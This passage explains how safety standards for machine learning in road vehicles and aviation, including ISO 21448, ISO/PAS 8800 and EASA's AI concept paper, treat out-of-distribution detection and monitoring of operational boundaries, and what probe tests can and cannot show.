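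ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a working classifier misreading a sign. As Borg and colleagues describe its process, engineers verify the system against known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known set. They also estimate how likely the system is to encounter scenarios that remain unknown. Probe inputs are well suited to the search, but a few hand-picked probes can't provide the estimate. Henriksson notes that the standard does not elaborate on how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning, such as an OOD detector. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, followed in December 2024.

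In aviation, the most detailed guidance is a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Issue 2, from 2024, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Torens and colleagues quote its objectives for applicants, several of which bear directly on probe tests:

- Applicants should define the parameters of the ODD and set requirements for monitoring it and for detecting OOD inputs.
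- The system should be able to "monitor that its inputs are within the specified operational boundaries", in both range and distribution.
- It should also monitor whether its outputs stay within their performance limits and the specified level of confidence.
- It should inform users of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act.
- Applicants should add a further layer of protection if the other measures leave too much risk.

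The second objective requires two different checks. A height of 45 metres is within the German drone's permitted range, but it is still unusual for the network if nearly all the training pictures were taken at 25 metres. The fourth and fifth objectives concern what happens after a warning, so a good detection rate can't satisfy them. None of the objectives specifies a detection rate, so the applicant has to derive one from the hazards and justify it.

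EASA's concept paper is guidance, not law. In November 2025 the agency published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, for public comment. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is preparing a separate aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was unfinished when Torens and colleagues published their results in September 2025.
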